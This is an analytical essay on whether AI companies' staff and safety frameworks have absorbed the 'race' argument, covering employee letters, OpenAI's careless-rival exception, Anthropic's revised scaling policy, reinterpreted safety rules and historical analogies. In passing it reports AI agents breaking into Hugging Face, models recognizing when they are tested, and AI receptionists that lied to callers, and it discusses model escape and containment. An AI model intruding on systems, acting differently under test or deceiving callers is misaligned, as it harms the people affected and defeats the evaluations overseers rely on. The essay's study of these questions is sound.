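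Some signers clearly objected to racing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and compared AI that improves AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google criticized a "mindless race" without assurances about safety. Alex Zhao of OpenAI warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, another signer, quit in September. But these people are unusually committed. Only 76 of the first 1,171 signers left a comment.

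The same letter can be read as accepting the race. Its signers wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and they addressed their request to the government rather than to their employers. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI went further in a comment that The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* quotes. He wrote that, by default, companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down," even if humanity would be better off with a slower arrival. An employee who believes this can sign the letter and keep training models without seeing a contradiction.

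Both readings are partly right because the letter's signers accepted only part of the race story. They accepted that a company can't easily slow down alone, but they did not write that rivals would behave worse. They also treated the race as a danger to escape, whereas in the race story it is a reason to hurry.

The letter is weak evidence of dissent from management. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the wording. Signing may have taken more nerve at Meta, which declined to comment, although the chief scientist of its AI division also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a reason to want their rivals restrained, because they were already under restraint themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government had recently caused Anthropic to suspend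 two models for several weeks and OpenAI to stagger the release of another.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. With invented payoffs for one company, that looks like this:

| Your company | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slows | 3 | 0 |
| Races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would get 3 if they both slowed down and only 1 if they both raced. Learning that the rival's engineers want to slow down doesn't help, because a company does best when it races and its rival slows down. For both to slow down, somebody has to enforce an agreement.

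But suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because there is little benefit in being first to build something you can't control. If the rival slows with probability q, slowing down is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Slowing is then better whenever q is above one half. In this game, companies need confidence in each other more than they need an enforcer, and a thousand public signatures might provide some of that confidence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at a rival company, Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind. He signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

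The normalization hypothesis is affected by whether the signers think they would stop if their rivals stopped, because the race does not constrain someone who would keep going anyway.

### What the staff believe

You can't tell from a list of signatures what share of employees agree, since people who didn't sign may have objected, worried about their jobs or never seen the letter. Interviews come closer to private opinion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and promised them anonymity. Seven worked at leading AI companies, and four had worked at one before.

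Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The companies were pursuing it anyway, and many of the researchers explained company decisions by competition. In 12 interviews, researchers expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves to avoid helping competitors. In 10, they expected financial pressure to lead companies to release such models publicly. A start-up founder said that the labs "need to and want to win against each other" and that holding a model back is expensive.

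Competition was thus the reason given both for keeping a model secret and for releasing it. Both explanations may be accurate, because competition can encourage either choice. But this also means an employee could cite the race to support almost any decision the company makes.

The interviews are weak evidence of whether staff think racing is justified. Field and colleagues asked about automated research, and people can predict that a company will do something without approving of it. Only 14% of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the researchers recruited some participants through personal connections and recommendations. Seven current employees is also a very small sample. Even if it were random and all seven agreed on something, the true share among their colleagues could be as low as about 65% (0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.65).

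No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample of AI company staff whether they believe the race story. Nobody outside the companies knows how many employees think a rival is close, how many think it would behave worse, or how many would therefore accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. These beliefs might also depend on the rival, since an employee could hold all of them about China but not about Google.

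Asking directly might not work, because employees may worry that their manager will see their answers. A list experiment avoids this problem. Researchers show half the staff four harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, are true of them. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "I would support a riskier release to stay ahead of a competitor." If the averages are 1.8 and 2.2, about 40% agree with the fifth statement, though no one has had to say whether they personally do. The method needs many participants. If answers typically vary by about one statement, even 200 employees in each half would give a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points.

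Employees may also be wrong about what their colleagues believe. Most people at a company might privately doubt the race story but assume that their colleagues believe it. They would then keep quiet about their doubts in meetings, and each would take the others' silence for agreement. The company would share a story that few of its employees believed. Public signatures could weaken this silence, but the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* endorsed only the part of the story about no company being able to stop alone. A doubter who read the list would have learned that colleagues fear the race, but little about whether they think their own company should be taking part in it.

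## Have AI companies written the race into their safety rules?

A company can act on the race story even if few employees believe it, as long as the story is written into the rules they follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety frameworks under which a competitor's behavior can change their own safety requirements.

### How a safety framework works

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It considers only "severe harm," meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

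Each kind has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

Before a release, OpenAI tests the model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders. If the group rates the model High, staff have to show that safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, reduce the risk enough. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified them. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

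Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, worked in much the same way. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The April 2025 framework has a section on marginal risk, the extra danger that OpenAI's model adds to a world that already contains other companies' models. It applies when another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability, but only if it

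1. judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
2. publicly acknowledges the change, and
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival's release as a trigger for the exception. The exception itself is slightly broader, since a model that a rival has built but not released could also trigger it.

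There is a reasonable argument for the exception when the danger is misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's unguarded model helps 20 criminals build a weapon. If OpenAI then removes its own filter, those 20 gain nothing, and perhaps one more person succeeds. The argument is much weaker when the danger is that a model acts on its own, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer. If each unguarded model has a 1% chance of escaping its owner's control, the chance that at least one of two escapes is about 2% (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). The exception has the same conditions for both dangers.

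The third condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the careless company, but it doesn't set a minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on an invented scale, a rival scoring 40 would let OpenAI drop to 41, and a later rival scoring 20 would let it drop to 21. The first condition might prevent this, but OpenAI itself assesses whether the overall risk has increased. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception soon after OpenAI published it.

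A less conspicuous part of the framework also takes rivals into account. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions don't apply here, so a rival's carelessness could make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the formal exception.

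### When Anthropic will delay

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Many of the strictest safeguards are only recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its promise to delay development now depends on the competition:

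| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close, and all of them have strong protections | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

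The last row is an inference, because the policy has no entry for the situation that the race story describes.

Even the first two promises cover only models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. They also require clear or strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic expects to lack in many cases. The second promise is fragile because it depends on every competitor having strong protections. If each of four rivals independently had a 70% chance of having them, all four would have them only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

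Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed three practical problems. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. Third, some protections for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the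 company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead," according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Version 3.0 also added obligations for Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to admit when a risk is high in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the existing danger, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in situations its promises don't cover. This permits a pause in the situation described in the last row of the table but doesn't require one.

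How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote an essay called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Readers of the copy on LessWrong disagreed about an early description of such policies, which mentioned delaying AI development "if needed." They debated whether that had ever meant a company would delay alone.

Google DeepMind made a more general reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google has since revised the document, so the current wording may differ.

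### Learning or normalizing?

A company might make a rule conditional on rivals because it has got used to the danger, or because it has learned that the old rule didn't work. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test, which they leave for others to carry out. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new safety information, and would qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. A company that is normalizing risk would revise its rules after competitive events, make their language more permissive, and further entrench its provisions about competitors.

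The table below applies the test to nine sets of changes. The Anthropic entries draw on the changelog in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The direction given for each set of changes is a matter of judgment.

| Revision | Direction | Reason the company gave | Nearest competitive event | Nearest safety finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024: full tests every six months instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mixed | Frequent testing left less time for thorough testing | None cited | Anthropic decided that an early level of self-copying ability did not need its stricter safeguards |
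| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025: new threshold for helping state weapons programs; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | None cited | None cited |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025: exception for careless rivals; persuasion removed from the framework; reports on safeguards added | Mixed | More developers, faster releases, stronger models | More companies building frontier models | OpenAI expected its models to be capable of severe harm soon |
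| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The main dangers didn't depend on insiders stealing a model | None cited | Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards that month |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026: delay depends on rivals; risk reports added | Looser on delay, tighter on reporting | Rivals, politics and unclear tests | OpenAI and Google released stronger models that month | Biological tests remained inconclusive |
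| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026: may pause in other situations; trust can request outside review | Tighter | Mostly clarification, for 3.1 | None cited | None cited |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026: new definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | To match the threat better | None cited | None cited |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026: narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports; public reports must disclose redactions | Mixed | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive | None cited | None cited |
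| OpenAI, August 2026: stricter monitoring and containment; rewrite of the framework under way | Tighter | Models were reaching the framework's thresholds | None cited | Hugging Face breach; Astra might be Critical |

The last row is the clearest case of tightening after a safety finding. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that tests then suggested Astra, an upcoming OpenAI model, might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring that uses about 20% extra computing, which is a lot for a company in a race to give up. OpenAI said the breach was not its only reason, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To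 Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The rewrite took longer than OpenAI expected in 2025, when it planned to update the framework before any model became Critical. It designated Astra Critical on September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company isolates models during research and monitors them in internal use. But a new framework does not seem to have been public by the end of that month, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the exception for careless rivals.

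Both revisions in which a company cited its competitors made a safety promise depend on those competitors. This is limited evidence of normalization because it is partly true by definition. A clause about competitors counts as both a loosening and a response to competition, so the two columns are bound to agree.

With only nine sets of changes, the result also depends on how a coder reads one document. Suppose a coder counts OpenAI's April 2025 revision and Anthropic's May 2025 and February 2026 revisions as loosening. Those three include both revisions that cited competitors. If citing competitors were unrelated to whether a revision loosened the rules, this would still happen about 8% of the time (3 in 36). If another coder decides that the new safeguards reports outweighed the exception in OpenAI's revision, only one of the two revisions that cited competitors counts as loosening. At least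 that much overlap would happen by chance about 42% of the time.

Anthropic's website makes the coding harder because its list of policy versions links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2 and 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0, where a reader would most need one.

Timing doesn't help much either, because rivals release models so often. If there are two notable releases a month, at random times, a revision has about an 86% chance of falling within two weeks of at least one (1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86). One event can also be both a rival's move and a safety finding. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cyberattacks, so Anthropic's staff could have seen it as a competitor's advance or as evidence of danger. Axios noted that Anthropic was also in its dispute with the Defense Department at the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced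 AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's April 2025 revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety testing. Shortened testing is a sign of production pressure, but it is neither a rival's move nor a safety finding.

The May 2025 revision shows a similar gap in the test, which is designed to detect a competitor's move, when the relevant event may have been Anthropic's own deadline. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it. The company may not have studied the standard closely until it mattered, and then revised it based on what it learned, or it may have made a hard requirement easier just in time.

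### Loosening a rule by reading it differently

A company can also loosen a rule without revising it. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, claims that several companies have done this.

Its best-documented case is GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before a model classified as High for cyberattacks is used on a large scale inside the company. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. According to Gallagher, OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only if a model could also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the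 wording was unambiguous.

The text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. OpenAI mentions long tasks in the column that describes the danger, but not in the neighboring column that lists the required safeguards. The more serious problem is that a safeguard may never apply if it is required only once someone has detected an ability that nobody can reliably measure. OpenAI could have assumed that the model had the ability until tests showed otherwise, which is how Anthropic says it handled its inconclusive biological tests.

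Gallagher describes two other cases:

- Google promised new risk evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026, it updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the update had been running on a new model.
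- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. One week later it released a programming model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to programming models.

The Midas Project wants stricter rules, and the companies' answers are reported secondhand. No company mentioned a rival in those answers. If competition played a part, it was probably through ordinary production pressure, without any company using a competitor clause.

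An outsider also could not easily have forced a different reading of the rules. California requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York has passed a similar law, but companies can choose which document to submit under these laws. Gallagher objects that, for California's law, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document that has no binding safeguards. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements, though it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

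### Is a published exception like a NASA waiver?

OpenAI's exception resembles NASA's formal waivers because the requirement stays in place and the company has to record any departure from it. Anthropic changed the requirement itself, so it has nothing to waive. But it kept its stricter recommendations in the same document and has to report whether it meets them. This gives outsiders a fixed standard to compare its practices against, which NASA's reviewers lacked.

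To justify an exception, NASA's engineers had to argue that the seals would hold, whereas a competitor clause lets an AI company point to the risks of a competitor's product instead of the safety of its own.

The main defense of these clauses is that a conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one that the company would break. If Anthropic would never have stopped while others continued, its old promise falsely reassured governments and its own staff. Anthropic says it chose to acknowledge the problem openly before its models reached the levels where the old promise would have been hardest to keep.

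In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that one original aim of such policies was to make developers act urgently on safeguards. But a rule that could force a ruinous delay, he argues, also gives staff a reason to find that a model is harmless. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict rule could encourage the kind of optimistic analysis that kept the shuttle flying.

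A board member defended the new flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison also works against the change, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to steer toward the Sirens. Ropes that came loose when they sang would have been useless. If competition is what tempts a company to take risks, a promise that lapses under competition fails when the company most needs it. Anthropic could reply that restraining itself doesn't stop its competitors.

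If the companies mainly lack confidence in each other, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could help slow other companies too. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they need a rule that binds everyone. OpenAI proposed something closer to that on November 30, 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Every leading developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. If a company refused to join, the others could still cite it to justify weaker safeguards of their own.

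## How do new hires come to accept the race story?

Most people at Anthropic arrived recently. The company grew from a little over 2,000 employees when its valuation was about $350 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA*) to about 5,300 by its stock-market listing in November 2026 (The Week, *Anthropic*). If the race story is common among them, they either believed it before they joined or learned it at work, and only the latter is socialization.

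### A critic of business at Ford

Dennis Gioia took a job at Ford in the summer of 1972, with a new MBA. His friends were astonished, because he had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticized companies in class as indifferent or unethical. Gioia (2013) recalls in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, an essay first published in 1992, that he told them he could change more from the inside.

He was soon competing for recognition with other new MBAs. The work was interesting, the pay was good, and he enjoyed succeeding more than he had expected. People at Ford felt besieged by foreign competition and new safety rules. He cut his hair and wondered whether he was now one of "us" or still one of "them."

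A year after joining Ford, he was coordinating about 100 recalls. The company's lawyers had banned the word "problem" in public, so service bulletins said "condition." Early on, he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody in danger, but that soon stopped.

Gioia's files included a few reports of Pintos catching fire after slow rear-end collisions. He had learned to look for frequent failures or a traceable cause, and the Pinto reports showed neither. One report included photographs of a car in which several people had died. It disturbed him, but he filed it with the others. Later he saw a burned car at a Ford depot and was revolted enough to ask his department to consider recalling the Pinto. Everyone, including Gioia, voted against it.

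The group then learned that fuel tanks had ruptured in eight of the eleven cars Ford crash-tested before the Pinto went on sale. Ford had modified the other three to protect the tank. But when the group compared the Pinto with competitors' small cars, it seemed "merely the worst of a bad lot," and Gioia again voted against a recall. He and his colleagues were judging their car by how dangerous their rivals' cars were, and OpenAI's exception for careless rivals allows the same kind of comparison.

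Gioia explains his votes by what psychologists call a script, a mental template people use to recognize a situation and decide how to respond. His script for recalls included no ethical question, so he never had to argue himself out of one. He lists other explanations, including intimidation and co-optation, and admits that his own may look self-serving. But he owned a Pinto the whole time and sold it to his sister, which is hard to explain if he secretly thought it was a firetrap. He also still believed for years after leaving Ford that he had voted correctly, so fear for his job can't be the whole explanation.

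In the popular version of the Pinto story, Ford's executives decided that paying for deaths was cheaper than an $11 repair. Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, used original documents and interviews to argue that nobody at Ford ever decided to market an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto was a routine outcome of separate units' work. The famous memo compared $137 million in costs with $49.5 million in benefits for 12.5 million cars and trucks, but there were two million Pintos, according to the article that made the scandal famous. Gioia's first vote fits Lee and Ermann's account well because he didn't yet know about the crash tests, but his second fits it less well because he knew about them by then.

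### Bomb designers who wanted to prevent war

Gioia had no worthy cause to justify his votes, but the scientists in Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) did. Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, studied weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory in California. The designers' politics ranged from liberal to conservative, and many had come for the physics and the working conditions rather than out of enthusiasm for bombs. At the laboratory, they came to share the belief that they built weapons so that nobody would ever use them.

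Secrecy helped, since people who can't discuss their work at home discuss it with colleagues. Nuclear tests also helped. Gusterson compares them to initiation rites and says that a designer who saw a device work as predicted became more confident that people could control such weapons.

The weapons scientists' belief in deterrence resembles the race argument, because in both cases people build a dangerous technology to prevent something worse. The scientists may have been right about deterrence, and the anthropologist Gusterson's interviews can't show whether they were. He also met most of them after they had joined, and people who found weapons work unthinkable had presumably never applied.

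### Four routes to agreement

Staff at an AI company could come to agree about the race in at least four ways, and several could operate at once.

| Route | Before joining | After a year | On leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company hires believers | Most already agree | Few have changed their minds | Most still agree, and leave for other reasons |
| Colleagues persuade newcomers | Many are doubtful or undecided | The same people now agree | Most still agree, at least for a while |
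| Doubters leave | Views are mixed | Agreement is higher, but nobody has changed their mind | Leavers doubt the story more than those who stay |
| Doubters keep quiet | Views are mixed | People agree in meetings but not in anonymous surveys | Some say what they thought all along |

Gioia defended his votes for years after he left Ford, which is what we would expect if the company had persuaded him. But without his memories of business school, he would look like someone who had always thought as Ford did. To distinguish people who were persuaded from people who already agreed, a researcher has to know what they believed before they joined.

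### What recruits already believe

Selection is especially plausible at Anthropic because applicants can read its argument before they apply, and those who find it absurd can apply elsewhere. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models. In 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduced a critic's list of complaints, which included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place."

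Friendship also brings in people with similar views, and some AI recruits evidently know the group and its ideas long before their first day. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society, was working at Stanford in May 2020 when he read OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model and became alarmed about what might follow. His friend Jack Clark later urged him to join Anthropic. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI could destroy humanity, while at school. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he lived in a shared house in London whose parties also attracted Logan Graham, who now leads Anthropic's testing for national-security threats. Three of the six people on Coxon's mathematics olympiad team later worked for AI companies. VoiceTel, the British company whose receptionists lied to callers, also recruited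 through its staff's friends.

However, people can worry about AI without believing the race story. When Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, he already worried about AI exceeding human abilities, but he assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if necessary. That is nearly the opposite of believing that nobody can risk stopping.

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes Amodei as saying that several employees refused offers from Meta. He accused Meta of trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission." He had an obvious reason to say this, and even if it is true, it doesn't show whether those employees already believed in the mission when they joined or came to believe in it later.

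Job advertisements, interview questions and onboarding documents would be better evidence than these biographies, because they would show what a company looked for and taught without depending on anyone's memory. Former employees say little about any of the three in their accounts. OpenAI hired Coxon through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI. The residency would have been a natural place to teach newcomers how the company saw its rivals, but Coxon's published recollections are about the technology.

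### Arguing with colleagues

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in 2022 after a conversation with a co-founder about making AI go well. Within weeks he was asking whether the work matched the mission. He thought Anthropic was prioritizing products such as automated customer support, which would fund larger models and more research. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* quotes his memoir: "My gut says we're not doing what matters." But he found his colleagues persuasive and couldn't win an argument with them, so he concluded that he had to work harder and find better evidence.

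In Ashforth and Anand's model, veterans encourage newcomers to blame their misgivings on inexperience. Vendrov seems to have treated his own misgivings in a similar way. However, people also lose arguments because they are wrong, and he describes leaders who could be receptive to criticism. He resigned in April 2023, so his colleagues may have won the arguments without convincing him. He held a junior role, wrote much of the account from memory, and warns readers not to treat his experience as a description of the whole company.

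Ganguli's team of nine looks rather like a social cocoon. Its members come to the office five days a week, eat and exercise together, take beach trips and have met one another's mothers. But Tom's Hardware reports that this closeness lets them disagree openly, and their job is to publish uncomfortable findings about AI. A newcomer might find it easier to voice doubts among friends.

Coxon gives the most direct description of what staff believe about the race. In the posts announcing his resignation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk."

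If he is right, the two companies need different explanations. An engineer who seldom thinks about catastrophe doesn't need a story about rivals to justify risking one. The story would matter most to people who already fear catastrophe, so a company that hires such people may have more use for it.

Coxon also told Axios that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). His colleagues called the current period the "endgame", according to Mediafax's *Ne-ar putea elimina pe toți până la sfârșitul deceniului*. A newcomer who adopts that word has already partly accepted that there is little time left for anything except winning.

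Some secondhand evidence suggests that leaders pass on such ideas. The Week, summarizing an article in The Washington Post, reports that Amodei often tells his staff about a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. A former employee said that many staff think it "responsible" for Anthropic to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI to benefit everyone. Neither statement shows that anyone changed their mind after joining.

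A new hire could also change her mind for good reasons, such as learning that a rival is much closer than outsiders think. Learning this from colleagues would not by itself make her change of mind normalization.

### Who leaves, and what they saw

Researchers at the investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

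These figures limit how much the departure of doubters can explain. Suppose that 90% of the people who stayed at Anthropic believe the race story, that everyone who left was a doubter, and that nobody changed their mind. Then 72% of the original hires (0.9 × 0.8) would have believed it when they arrived. The equivalent share at OpenAI would be about 60%. Even in this extreme case, departures alone could not have made a mostly doubtful group of recruits nearly unanimous.

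Some doubters move to another company in the same race. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Coxon made that move because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Mediafax. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, made it in 2024. Others leave AI companies altogether. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a research organization that tests AI models. He later wrote that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people and that "we may not survive this."

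Barkett and colleagues cite public resignations by safety researchers as evidence of structural secrecy, because the researchers' concerns may never have reached the people who decide. But the resignations would also occur if executives heard the concerns and disagreed. It helps to separate what former employees witnessed from what they concluded.

| Former employee | Saw or heard directly | Inferred |
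| --- | --- | --- |
| William Saunders, left OpenAI in February 2024 | Security gaps that he said would have let hundreds of engineers steal its best models | OpenAI might be building the Titanic of AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in April 2024 | Exit terms that discouraged criticism | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it approached AGI |
| Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024 | His team struggled to get computing power | Products had taken priority over safety |
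| Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 | Colleagues who expressed fear in private; models that recognized tests | Pressure to race will lead companies to cut corners |

The three accounts from 2024 are mostly about production pressure and what OpenAI did under it. They contain much less about why colleagues accepted the situation, so they are weak evidence of persuasion.

Coxon's account is more directly about beliefs, but he had spent only four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, yet he told Axios the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and was concerned about what it would do later. In November, he told an audience at Stanford that AI companies only give "lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of staff, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He cited no internal message or conversation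 to support this claim about executives' motives. If the claim is true, the executives believe that many of their employees have serious doubts.

At least one current employee has partly disputed his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed that staff really think AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% in the next decade, according to Caras y Caretas' *Investigador de Anthropic renunció porque la IA “podría matarnos a todos”*. But he said Anthropic was doing everything it could, and he considered the risk from current models low. He also admitted that the company had no plan for solving the problems of superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This admission is more believable because he has a reason to defend his employer. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

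Both men therefore support Coxon's claim that fear is common inside Anthropic, but they don't show whether staff accept the danger because of the race. Hubinger may stay because he thinks his research reduces the danger, whoever is ahead.

### Reasons to keep quiet

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise. Such terms would have made departures look friendlier than they were, so a count of public criticism from people who left before May 2024 would have underestimated how many had doubts.

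About a quarter of the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, although OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have disliked publicity.

Coxon's former colleague Will DePue described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns, and his friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit over ethics. A company could employ many people like him without anybody knowing. However, Coxon said he was only repeating in public what researchers already discuss in private. If so, researchers know about each other's fears and stay silent mostly with outsiders. They may be less open about whether their own company should be racing, since saying it shouldn't would be a criticism of their coworkers.

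### Money, small steps and a lesser evil

Ashforth and Anand's three routes into a doubtful practice all have some support here, but the support differs.

There is good evidence of rewards that could co-opt new hires. The Week reports that nearly all of Anthropic's employees became millionaires when it went public. In 2026, new employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. But Coxon quit two months before reaching that point, and Vendrov had been so preoccupied with other things that he hadn't thought about his shares. The rewards did not sway people who left early, so their cases can't show how the rewards affected those who stayed.

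Coxon still owns OpenAI shares. When asked at Stanford why he hadn't given them up, he said, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money." He speaks out about OpenAI anyway. He also recognizes the conflict, which would presumably be harder if his beliefs had adjusted to his income.

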